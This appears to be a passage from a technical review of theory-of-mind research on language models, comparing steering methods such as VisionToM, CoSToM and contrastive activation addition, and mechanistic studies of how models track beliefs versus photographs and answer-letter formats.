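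This procedure implies that VisionToM's correction varies with the input, unlike the constant vectors described so far. A network that receives a head's output can respond differently to different clips, so it may do some of the processing that the language model would otherwise have to do. The team's description is inconsistent, however, because it also refers to fixed, precomputed vectors.

The networks are large relative to their training data. Each has about 65,500 weights, so with 64 heads and 2 to 15 clusters per head, there are between 8 and 63 million weights to train per question type. The team trained the networks on 30% of EgoToM, or about 100 questions of each type, and tested them on the other 70%. Training took about an hour on the team's hardware, plus 12 minutes for the probes.

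### Gains by question type

The table gives accuracy on goal / belief / action questions, in percent. The models saw 24 frames of each clip and no narration.

| Edit | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 / 38.9 / 24.0 | 86.9 / 35.6 / 31.1 | 87.0 / 43.6 / 37.1 |
| Random vectors | 62.1 / 39.2 / 25.4 | 87.1 / 36.0 / 31.9 | 86.2 / 43.6 / 39.1 |
| Visual part only | 73.2 / 39.2 / 25.3 | 88.9 / 35.6 / 33.2 | 89.8 / 45.3 / 40.3 |
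| Reasoning part only | 72.6 / 45.3 / 29.0 | 88.4 / 40.6 / 37.5 | 89.0 / 50.9 / 49.2 |
| Both parts | 74.5 / 45.3 / 29.7 | 88.9 / 42.0 / 37.6 | 91.5 / 59.8 / 57.3 |
| Both parts, reversed | 50.6 / 20.6 / 10.1 | 60.3 / 24.3 / 14.3 | 79.7 / 35.5 / 25.8 |

The controls are better than GridToM's. Random vectors have almost no effect, even though the team reports the best of its random results. Reversing the edit lowers every score and pushes LLaVA's action score to 10.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The direction is clearly related to which answer is right.

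It is less clear that the edit has to do with mental states. As with CAA, it may represent only whether an answer fits, and the team didn't test it on ordinary questions about the clips. The leftover pattern in the answer options could also affect the scores. A model that always avoided GPT-4-Turbo's favourite actions would score about 31%, and one that always chose them would score 6%. LLaVA's scores of 29.7% with the edit and 10.1% with its reverse both fall within that range. The 72-billion-parameter model's 57.3% is well above it, so that model must be using the video. Running the steered models with a blank clip would show how much of each gain depends on the footage.

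In both of the smaller models, the reasoning part, which comes from contrasting right answers with wrong ones, accounts for nearly all of the gain on beliefs, and the visual part adds no more than random vectors do. The visual part helps mainly with goals, where LLaVA had the most room to improve.

Liu's team argues that its adversarial alterations produce a better visual vector than random noise does. In the published comparison, LLaVA scores 70.4 / 39.2 / 24.9 with noise and 74.5 / 45.3 / 29.7 with the adversarial clips, but the adversarial scores come from the complete edit. If the noise scores come from the visual part alone, they should be compared with the adversarial scores for that part, 73.2 / 39.2 / 25.3. The adversarial clips then have a small advantage on goals and almost none elsewhere.

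The largest gains come from the largest model, which is unusual evidence because most work in this field tests models a tenth of its size. The test set has about 240 questions of each type, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about three points. The six-point gains in the 7-billion-parameter models are therefore modest evidence, but the largest model's gains of 16 points on beliefs and 20 on actions are unlikely to be due to chance. The steered 72-billion-parameter model also outscores two newer unsteered models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview (51.3% on beliefs and 55.6% on actions) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B (51.3% and 44.4%), though neither of those had labelled EgoToM questions to learn from. The team didn't try putting some of its labelled questions in a prompt or fine-tuning a model on them.

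The edits partly carry over to another benchmark. On MMToM-QA's household videos without text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 47.0% of belief questions correctly. Vectors from EgoToM raised this to 64.3%, and vectors fitted to MMToM-QA raised it to 70.7%. The transfer result is better evidence than the EgoToM scores that the gains don't come only from quirks in one set of answer options, though both benchmarks use multiple choice.

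### Answers in the models' own words

Liu's team also removed the options and let the models write their own answers. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the team accepted a label only when the copies agreed. Three volunteers checked the labels and agreed with 96.2% of the truth labels and 93.5% of the informativeness labels.

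| True and informative (%) | Goal | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 8.5 → 27.2 | 19.2 → 30.8 | 14.4 → 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.4 → 35.4 | 23.7 → 27.9 | 18.6 → 22.7 |

Qwen's large gain on goals comes mostly from giving informative answers more often. Their share rose from 14.2% to 45.9%, while the share of true answers rose only from 76.1% to 78.2%. In one example, the unsteered model replies that a video of someone painting a bench gives no information about future goals. On beliefs and actions, Qwen's answers were already informative, and its truth scores rose by about five points.

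LLaVA's gains must instead come from more accurate answers, because the judges rated at least 99.5% of its answers as informative with or without steering. Both steered models still give a true and informative answer to fewer than a third of the belief questions.

### Reading a negotiation through a second copy

In conversation, a model has to act on what it infers. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) give the example of two campers dividing food, water and firewood. When asked what the other camper wants, a model correctly answers "firewood", but it offers water when simply asked to continue the negotiation. It makes a sensible offer if the instruction tells it to consider the other person's mental state. They aim to get the model to act on what it infers by working inside the model, without relying on the prompt.

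Li, Shi and Deng presented the method at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two existing dialogue datasets. NegotiationToM contains questions about what each negotiator wants, believes and intends. PersuasiveToM has similar questions about a persuader and the person being persuaded.

The method loads two copies of the same model. The first, the encoder, reads the dialogue. The second, the decoder, receives a question but not the dialogue. The researchers patch the encoder's activations at one layer into the decoder, which has to answer from those. If it answers correctly, the activations must contain enough information for it to work out the answer.

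The next table shows Llama's accuracy, in percent, on desire / belief / intention questions before any training. The first row gives its accuracy without patching.

| Layer patched from | NegotiationToM, first negotiator | PersuasiveToM, persuadee |
|---|---|---|
| No patching | 39.8 / 19.6 / 18.0 | 68.9 / 62.1 / 87.8 |
| 2 | 40.8 / 25.0 / 13.9 | 70.0 / 49.5 / 87.1 |
| 6 | 39.0 / 23.2 / 9.3 | 65.9 / 47.5 / 88.1 |
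| 10 | 22.4 / 11.5 / 5.8 | 59.1 / 36.0 / 72.6 |
| 15 | 8.4 / 9.6 / 7.3 | 24.8 / 19.0 / 34.7 |
| 24 | 2.4 / 8.9 / 4.8 | 7.1 / 5.9 / 8.6 |

Information about mental states is most readable in the early layers, and Li, Shi and Deng conclude that the model mainly encodes it there. A simpler interpretation is that early activations are still close to the words of the dialogue, so patching them in would be much like giving the decoder the text and having it infer the mental states in its own layers. This would explain why the early-layer scores are mostly close to those without patching.

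The information may still be present in the deep layers despite the poor results there, because the decoder may be unable to use activations in that form. In the text experiments, probes for a character's belief became accurate only in the middle layers. Li, Shi and Deng also trained linear probes on NegotiationToM and again found the most usable information in early layers. But a probe may be able to predict a desire from a phrase such as "I need firewood", which takes much less inference than working out what someone failed to see.

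They also suggest that Llama's representation of the persuader develops in stages, with belief most readable at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6, though each peak is only about one point above the next-best layer.

### CoSToM changes the weights

The second stage is training, although the paper calls it activation steering. The decoder answers a mental-state question from the patched activations, and the loss is

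L = −log P(correct answer | patched activations, question)

The decoder's weights stay frozen, but the error signal passes back through it, across the patch and into the encoder. There it updates LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the weights, in the layers up to the patch. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W + 2BA

where B and A are narrow matrices and the factor 2 follows from the team's settings. With the team's rank of 16, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The adapters for a whole Llama layer have about 1.3 million. Training only the first few layers may therefore involve fewer numbers than VisionToM's correction networks, even though VisionToM leaves the model's weights alone.

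CoSToM's training sets contain 1,335 examples for NegotiationToM and 10,355 for PersuasiveToM, and training lasts up to ten passes through the data. CoSToM is a form of fine-tuning and doesn't add a fixed vector while the model runs, so its results can't show what steering an unchanged model would achieve.

Accuracy rose sharply in the cases for which Li, Shi and Deng give figures. When they patched from layer 24 of Llama, accuracy on the first negotiator's desires rose from 2.4% to 51.5%. The untrained model scored 39.8% without patching, however, so the rise from 2.4% overstates the improvement. The loss also rewards the encoder for producing activations that the decoder can read, so part of the gain may come from a change in the activations' format.

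On PersuasiveToM, accuracy on questions about the persuader's desire rose from 51.0% to 99.2% at layer 2. However, the untrained Qwen model scored 98.5% on these questions without patching, while Llama scored 37.9%. This large a gap between models of similar size suggests that the questions are easy once a model knows how the benchmark labels desires. Llama may have learned those labels more than how to understand persuaders.

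### How judges scored the replies

Li, Shi and Deng tested whether the training helps in conversation by giving the frozen decoder the trained encoder's activations and asking it for the next line of dialogue. They used 100 negotiation dialogues and 200 persuasion dialogues, cut off at the beginning, middle or end. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and three graduate students scored each reply from 0 to 1 for theory of mind, coherence and strategy. The students didn't know which method had produced each reply, and they agreed well with one another.

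The table shows the students' scores in that order, multiplied by 100. MindDial is an earlier method in which the model writes down the other person's mental state before replying. LatentQA trains the decoder instead of the encoder.

| Method | Negotiation, Llama | Negotiation, Qwen | Persuasion, Llama | Persuasion, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 16.5 / 43.0 / 46.0 | 14.0 / 44.5 / 45.0 | 16.5 / 52.0 / 31.0 | 14.5 / 51.5 / 30.5 |
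| MindDial, prompt only | 27.5 / 51.0 / 47.5 | 16.0 / 45.0 / 42.0 | 38.5 / 53.5 / 42.0 | 49.5 / 61.0 / 51.5 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 36.0 / 54.5 / 51.5 | 19.0 / 50.0 / 48.0 | 59.0 / 68.5 / 61.5 | 63.5 / 71.5 / 65.5 |
| LoRA on all layers | 31.0 / 53.5 / 56.0 | 23.5 / 50.5 / 51.5 | 48.5 / 79.0 / 67.0 | 44.5 / 79.5 / 66.0 |
| LatentQA | 18.5 / 34.0 / 31.5 | 28.0 / 35.0 / 32.0 | 27.5 / 44.0 / 28.5 | 64.0 / 76.5 / 64.5 |
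| CoSToM | 48.5 / 58.0 / 59.5 | 56.5 / 71.0 / 68.0 | 71.5 / 80.5 / 74.0 | 76.0 / 84.0 / 79.5 |

CoSToM comes first in every column, but its lead depends on the judge. Li, Shi and Deng highlight a sixfold rise in Llama's theory-of-mind score for negotiation, from 8.1 to 49.9, with Llama as the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the score rises from 17.9 to 46.7, and the students' scores also rise about threefold. On strategy, CoSToM and all-layer LoRA score about the same under GPT-5.1 when Llama is the base model (57.1 against 57.6 in negotiation, and 74.4 against 72.9 in persuasion), but CoSToM leads by 13 to 15 points when the base model is Qwen.

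The theory-of-mind score depends heavily on wording. In the negotiation rubric, full marks require explicit phrases such as "You believe that...", and a reply with no psychological phrasing gets zero. A camper who says "Take all the firewood, and I'll keep the water" would therefore score zero, even though the offer acts on the other person's wishes. This means the score can't show whether the gap between knowing and doing has closed.

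The strategy score is more relevant, but it also rewards cooperative language, and the judges rated single replies. The experiment didn't measure whether negotiators reached better deals or persuadees changed their minds. Those outcomes also matter for judging how much such training could help someone manipulate people.

### Against a better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning

CoSToM beats both kinds of prompt by the students' scores. The direct prompt was already strong in one respect, because the sample negotiation instruction tells the model to consider the other agent's desires, beliefs and intentions, "even those are not explicitly stated". CoSToM's decoder receives such instructions too, so its results still rely on a prompt that mentions mental states. An obvious further baseline is a prompt that tells the model to name the other person's belief and then make a concrete, balanced offer,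 which the rubric rewards. That might raise the scores without any training.

The fine-tuning baselines learned from the same mental-state questions as CoSToM and then had to write dialogue. Unlike an ordinary fine-tuned dialogue model, none of them learned from examples of good negotiation or persuasion. The comparison suggests that training the early layers of a separate encoder works better than training more of the model when those questions are the only training data. Li, Shi and Deng also used the best patching layer for CoSToM, which gives it an advantage if they chose that layer using the test scores.

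*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of steering with its alternatives, though it does not involve mental states. It tested ways of making Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in replies to requests about something else. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

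Across 500 concepts, prompting averaged 0.894 and LoRA fine-tuning 0.615. The best steering method, which learns to detect and steer at the same time, reached 0.543. Adding an average-difference vector, much like CAA's, scored 0.239, and adding a probe's weight vector, as Zhu and colleagues did with attention heads, scored 0.098. Yet the probes were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly, at least when applied to whole layers. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the request.

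Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later narrowed the gap between steering and fine-tuning. In *Steering LLMs?*, they steered Gemma-2-9B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Wu and colleagues had found that this worked badly. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to match features to topics, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On topics from several forums, the steered model scored about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning baseline, but prompting still scored higher. The comparison favours steering, because they kept only the topics that best matched a feature. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

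This ranking may not hold for belief tests. A prompt can name the Golden Gate Bridge, but it can't state which belief is correct without giving away the answer. If a bias hides a distinction the model has already made, as it seems to in Mistral, a steering vector might remove the bias more reliably than an instruction.

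## What the belief-sensitive heads compute

The direction that changed most of Mistral's answers came from a probe for statements that are true for the character and false for the omniscient reader. Zhu and colleagues interpret such directions as representing beliefs. But a statement can also be true according to an outdated record, such as a photograph of Noor's pitcher taken before the swap, and false for the reader. A head could pick out the false-belief stories by detecting that an earlier state differs from the present one, without representing Noor as having a mind. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to identify the computation, but none examined the heads that the steering experiments edited, so they bear only indirectly on those experiments.

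### Outdated photographs

The comparison with photographs comes from developmental psychology. In *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, Zaitchik-Samet (1989) first replicated the standard result with 30 children. In one of her puppet stories, Big Bird hides his cookies in a shoebox while Cookie Monster is downstairs watching television. Asked where Cookie Monster thinks the cookies are, children of about three were right 20% of the time, children of about four 80%, and children approaching five every time. Children who answered wrongly always gave the cookies' real location.

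Some psychologists thought that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they misunderstand how minds come to know things. If so, they should have no trouble with representations that aren't mental. Zaitchik-Samet tested this by telling preschoolers a story in which someone photographs an object before it moves, then asking where the object is in the picture. They found this no easier than the question about beliefs, and attempts to make it easier didn't help. She concluded that their difficulty with false beliefs is part of a larger problem with representations.

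In a second experiment, three-year-olds did attribute a false belief correctly when the experimenter only told them where the object was and they never saw it there. When they failed, it seems to have been because they could not set aside the true location after seeing it, which resembles the bias towards the facts in models such as Mistral.

One weakness of the control is that an old photograph is outdated rather than false. It shows where the object was, whereas Cookie Monster's belief is about where the object is now. A signpost that still points to the old place would be a closer match, because it gives the wrong present location but has no mind.

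### Heads that respond to a mismatch

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Sahin (2026) applied the photograph control to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It has 14 billion parameters, about twice as many as the models in most steering experiments. The thesis compares three explanations of how such a model passes false-belief tests. The model might have circuitry specialised for reasoning about minds, have memorised the usual stories and their answers, or use general-purpose computations.

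Sahin's main method was causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a component carries information that the answer depends on. Suppose Maxi doesn't see the chocolate being moved in one prompt but does in another. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, copies one head's output from the first run into the second, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the answer changes to the blue cupboard, where the chocolate used to be, the head's output helped determine it. In the equivalent pair of prompts for the photograph condition, the picture would be taken before the move in one and after it in the other.

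The prompts came in matched sets that varied the agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. Varying the answer separately matters because a head might encode only the answer word, such as "blue", rather than the agent's belief. Sahin also compared the heads' activity patterns across prompts to see which prompts the model represents similarly.

One group of heads in the middle layers tracks whether an initial representation still matches the current state of the world. These heads affect the answer whether that representation is an agent's belief or a photograph, even though the photograph stories have no agent. A separate group in later layers retrieves the word for the answer. Sahin argues that this is evidence against both memorisation and circuitry specialised for minds, and suggests that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer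 matches reality.

Zhu and colleagues' joint direction comes close to representing such a mismatch, but this is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and methods. The thesis also covers only one model, and the heads that matter in both kinds of story could work alongside others that matter only for beliefs.

### Looking up who did what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 405B. Most smaller models they tried couldn't do the task reliably.

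Their stories follow a fixed pattern. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't see it being filled. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, an internal label that records whether it came first or second of its kind. It then answers a question about Carla's cup in two lookups:

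1. At the word "coffee", the model has stored the IDs for "second character" and "second object" beside the ID for "second drink". The question supplies the first two, and the model uses them to find the third.
2. The model uses the ID for "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

Attention heads can perform such lookups because they work by matching. With r_t for the residual stream at position t, a head gives position s a weight proportional to

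exp( (W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d )

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors they produce. If the ID at the end of the question and the copy stored at "coffee" give vectors that point the same way, the head attends to "coffee" and brings back the information stored there. Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback.

The best evidence that the model first represents the answer by its position in the story comes from an experiment with two stories. In the original story, the first drink is "beer" and the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The team copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first, one layer at a time. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered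 "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This result is expected if the copied vector encodes "first drink", but not if it contains the word "tea" or a memorised answer. When they did it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the last token encodes the drink itself.

Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which change the right answer about Bob from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying the activity at this sentence from another story changes the model's answer only when done in layers 10 to 23, and copying the activity at the question and answer changes it only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changes only if both are copied. This fits a lookback whose two matching parts are in different places, so that replacing only one breaks the match. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what this lookback retrieves,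 though they think it is the ID of the character being observed.

The first two lookups are not specific to reasoning about minds. A model could use them to work out which drink is in which cup, and Prakash and colleagues describe the lookback as basic to reasoning about a text. The visibility step is closer to theory of mind, but a sentence about which way a security camera was pointing might trigger the same process.

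These stories also lack the central conflict of the false-belief test. Bob's bottle is never refilled, so no character holds an outdated belief. A character who can't see an action has no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, where beliefs do go out of date. They analysed only cases that the model answered correctly, so their account explains success better than the failures that steering is meant to fix.

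### A stored value and a switch

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han study the conflict between belief and fact. A typical text reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order. The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They propose that the model stores each colour in a "value slot" that doesn't mark whether the colour is believed or real, and that a "router" at the end of the question selects which colour to report. Both terms refer to small sets of directions in the residual stream.

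To find them, the team used distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions R such that swapping activity along them changes the answer in a chosen way. If x is the activation in one text and x′ the activation in another, the swap produces

x + R Rᵀ (x′ − x)

The change leaves the model's weights and everything outside the chosen directions as they were. Unlike a steering vector, it depends on what the second text contains.

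The slot experiment trained directions at the colour word to control answers about Anna's belief, then used them on questions about reality. Averaged over this test and its reverse, the directions kept 95% of their effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. The same directions therefore hold a colour whether it is a belief or a fact. Yet a linear probe at the colour word could tell believed colours from real ones perfectly in nearly every layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a probe can read a distinction that the directions controlling the answer don't carry. Inference-time intervention (ITI) chooses its heads by probe accuracy, so it can select heads that encode this distinction but don't use it to control the answer.

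To test the router, Steele and colleagues took activity from the end of a text about a different object in a third colour, such as one in which a character believes that a bowl is green. They copied part of this activity into the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour, red. The model switched to blue, the colour Anna believes the object is, every time, and never said green. The copied activity therefore carried an instruction to report the belief, but not the content of any belief. A separate set of directions does the same for reality, and neither set works well in place of the other.

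The models appear to use these directions in normal operation. When the team ablated (removed) the matching router from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to zero on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

However, the texts are simple and label one colour as believed and the other as real, so the router may only need to select the sentence with the right label. It still worked when Steele and colleagues replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced", so it does not depend on a single verb, but they tested this on only one model. In the Qwen models, adding the belief signal to a question that already asked about a belief partly disrupted the answer. A constant steering vector may do the same.

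Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs inferred from perception, using separate texts in which an observer watches one of two people paint a cup. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. Directions trained on inferred beliefs also controlled stated ones, and vice versa, so the model seems to store both kinds in the same slot. They suggest that the lookback fills the slot when the model has to infer a belief, and that a belief stated in the text goes in directly.

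In both accounts, the model stores information at the relevant words as it reads and retrieves it to answer a question, and the end of the question determines what it retrieves. Sahin's late heads, which fetch the answer, fit the last step. The accounts may describe the same parts, since Steele and colleagues think the router could be close to the pointer that starts a lookback, though they haven't tested this. All three studies used a version of Qwen2.5-14B, so an experimenter could test this directly by switching off Sahin's mismatch heads and checking whether the router still works.

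### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

If the mechanism is general, directions trained on beliefs should also work for other contexts that differ from reality. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, tested this on three models with about 3 billion parameters. The test texts describe, for example, a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, in someone's belief, yesterday, or "if things were different".

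Directions trained on one context also controlled the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the training context, the average effect on other contexts was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Beliefs were not distinct from the other contexts, and directions for paintings transferred least well. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions for the value of an inferred belief controlled the inferred contents of a picture almost completely, at 0.996.

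These results agree with Sahin's, but a painting, unlike an outdated photograph, doesn't require the model to keep track of an earlier state. A painted cup can be green even if no real cup ever was. The results also don't rule out a switch specific to beliefs. The team found separate routers for what Alice believes and what she used to believe, but it has not run the same strict comparison between beliefs and pictures.

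The companion paper also reports results for a steering vector built from average differences, as in contrastive activation addition (CAA). In Qwen2.5-3B, this vector switched the answer to the painted colour in 48% of cases. Twenty random directions of the same strength did so in 16% to 58% of cases, so the vector was no better than chance. Swapping activity along four learned directions switched the answer every time. A model can thus have a general switch that a simple steering vector fails to operate. The spread among the random directions also shows that a single random control can establish little.

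The other finding may help explain why steering improves stated beliefs more than predicted actions. The team gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions trained to change the reported colour changed it every time but never changed who received the object. A different set of directions changed the recipient every time but the reported colour in only 32% of cases. But in Falcon3-3B, changing the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. The texts contain no beliefs, but the results show that an edit can change what a model reports without changing what the model infers from that information. Steering that corrects a model's statement about Noor's milk might likewise leave its prediction of her next action unchanged.

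### A small set of sensitive weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the AxBench team) looked for specialisation in the model's weights. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published their study, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, in August 2025 under the title *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. It identifies an extremely small set of parameters and shows that disturbing them lowers performance on theory-of-mind tests. At first sight, this looks like evidence for a component dedicated to theory of mind.

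The other effects of disturbing these weights suggest otherwise. Petrova (2025), *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, a news account of the work, reports that the damage extends to general language comprehension. Disturbing the weights also destabilises the attention sink, the position, usually the first token, that many heads attend to when they have nothing useful to retrieve. A news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, links the models' social reasoning to rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing word order.

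Rotary encoding turns each vector by an angle that depends on its position in the text. If R_m is the rotation for position m, a query q at position m and a key k at position n match to the degree

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

so the match depends on the distance between the words as well as on their content. Every lookup of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe passes through this calculation. Damage to it should therefore impair belief questions along with anything else that requires finding the right word in a long passage.

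To show that the weights are specialised for theory of mind, an experimenter would have to damage them and find that the model gets worse at belief questions but not at equally hard questions about photographs or past events. Finding other weights with the opposite pattern would be stronger evidence. A test that compares only social tasks can't settle this. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) argues that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. An overlap between those two abilities could come from a shared model of people, but also from general processing that both need.

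### Raising false-belief scores without a mind

If the heads signal a mismatch between an earlier state and the present one, steering in that direction would raise FB in any model that tends to answer with the present state, whether or not the model represents anyone's mind.

The steered Mistral gave an outdated belief in six true-belief stories, which supports this explanation over a switch to the character's point of view. In the story about Hiro's bonsai, for example, Hiro saw the damage, so a model that had only switched to reporting his belief should still have answered correctly.

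A mismatch signal could also explain why Mistral's answers changed far more often in false-belief stories than in true-belief ones. The signal would already be stronger in stories where the character missed the event, so the same amount of steering would push more of them past the point where the answer changes. A better Both score therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a belief or some other record that may be out of date to distinguish the two versions.

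One reply is that this is how belief tracking works. A model that records what each character saw, keeps it separate from the facts and retrieves it for the right question has done what the false-belief test requires, even if it would use the same heads to track what a photograph shows. People also use general memory and attention to follow what others know. On this view, Sahin's result shows how the model tracks beliefs and gives no reason to deny that it does.

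The reply is sound but incomplete, because beliefs differ from photographs in two ways that matter outside the test. Unlike a photograph, a belief changes when its owner sees or hears something new, and it combines with desires to produce actions. The visibility experiments suggest that models can track such changes in simple texts. Steele and colleagues did not test whether models can predict actions from beliefs, which is also where steering has helped least. A general mechanism that did both could reasonably be called belief tracking, but retrieving the earlier state would not be enough.

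### Testing belief steering on photographs

To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter can fit a steering direction on belief stories and test it on photograph stories. Like the belief stories, the photograph stories need two versions: one where someone takes the picture before the object moves, so the right answer is the old place, and one where they take it afterward, so the right answer is the new place. The experimenter should choose the heads or layer and the steering strength using only the belief stories.

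For a model that starts with a bias towards the facts, the explanations predict different changes in accuracy.

| What the steering direction does | Belief: character missed the move | Belief: character saw the move | Photo taken before the move | Photo taken after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards the earlier state | rises | falls | rises | falls |
| Strengthens any record that can differ from the facts | rises | no loss | rises | no loss |
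| Strengthens beliefs only | rises | no loss | no change | no change |

Real results would probably be mixed. Weak steering could hide the difference between the first two rows, so the experimenter should test a range of strengths, including some high enough to make the answers worse. The unsteered model may also answer nearly all the photograph questions correctly, leaving little room for improvement. In that case, the experimenter could still check whether steering changes the probabilities of the two answers.

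Besides random directions, two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Signpost stories would separate records that are merely old from those that misrepresent the present. Fitting a direction on photographs and testing it on beliefs would show whether the transfer works both ways. If the photograph direction raised the Both score on BigToM as much as the belief direction did, that gain would not depend on having learned from beliefs.

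None of the steering studies described so far ran this test. Sahin's heads and the transfer between beliefs and pictures in Qwen2.5-14B both suggest that a belief direction would also affect the photograph stories. Neither indicates whether it would improve both versions or only shift answers towards the old place.

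## Whether a gain follows the meaning or the answer format

When Zhu and colleagues steered DeepSeek on BigToM, nearly all the changed answers switched to the letter a. A vector meant to change how a model handles beliefs can therefore change which letter it prefers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated effects on meaning from effects on letter choice by building a vector once, freezing it, and changing which letter stands for which answer. None of its tests involves beliefs, so the results reveal a risk for theory-of-mind steering but don't show that it has occurred.

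### One vector, six answer keys

The main test uses NormBank, a dataset of everyday situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Each prompt describes a situation and lists the options (A for taboo, B for normal, C for expected), and the model answers with a letter. Gao and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same setting and behaviour but different correct labels, and recorded the model's activation at the last token before the answer. They averaged the differences to get a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector, for instance from taboo to expected. They then added the vector at the same token, in a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024.

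In this answer key, C means "expected", so making that meaning more likely and making the letter C more likely have the same effect on the score. Changing the key distinguishes the two. Suppose A now means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". If the vector follows the meaning it was built to promote (semantic-label following), it makes A more likely. If it follows the letter that "expected" had when the researchers extracted the vector (extraction-index following), it still makes C more likely.

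If Δs(A) is the change that steering makes to the log-probability of answering A, the two effects of the taboo-to-expected vector under the new key are

semantic-label effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

extraction-index effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

In an invented example, steering changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −1.2, −0.9 and +1.8. The semantic-label effect is −0.3, which means steering has made "expected" slightly less likely relative to "taboo". The extraction-index effect is 3.0, so steering has multiplied the odds of C against A by about 20 (e³), even though C now means "normal".

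The measured effects look much like this. The table shows their averages over the four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
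| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under all five new keys, the vector shifts the model more toward the old letter than toward the intended meaning. Its effect on meaning ranges from 2.18 to −0.97, and under two keys it shifts the model away from the intended meaning.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the original gain came from the letters. Suppose steering adds one fixed push towards the old letter and another towards the intended meaning. Three of the new keys swap two labels and leave the third in place. Averaged over those three keys, the extraction-index effect reflects only the push towards the letter (3.63), and the semantic-label effect reflects only the push towards the meaning (0.92). These add up to 4.55, close to the 4.63 measured under the original key,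 so about four-fifths of the apparent gain came from the letters.

### Differences between models

In the original prompts, A is also always in the top row and C in the bottom row, so a vector might favour a position in the list. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six keys with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which makes 108 formats for each vector. C, Z and 3 count as the same index because each is third in its set.

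| Model | Effect on meaning | Effect on index | Effect on row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
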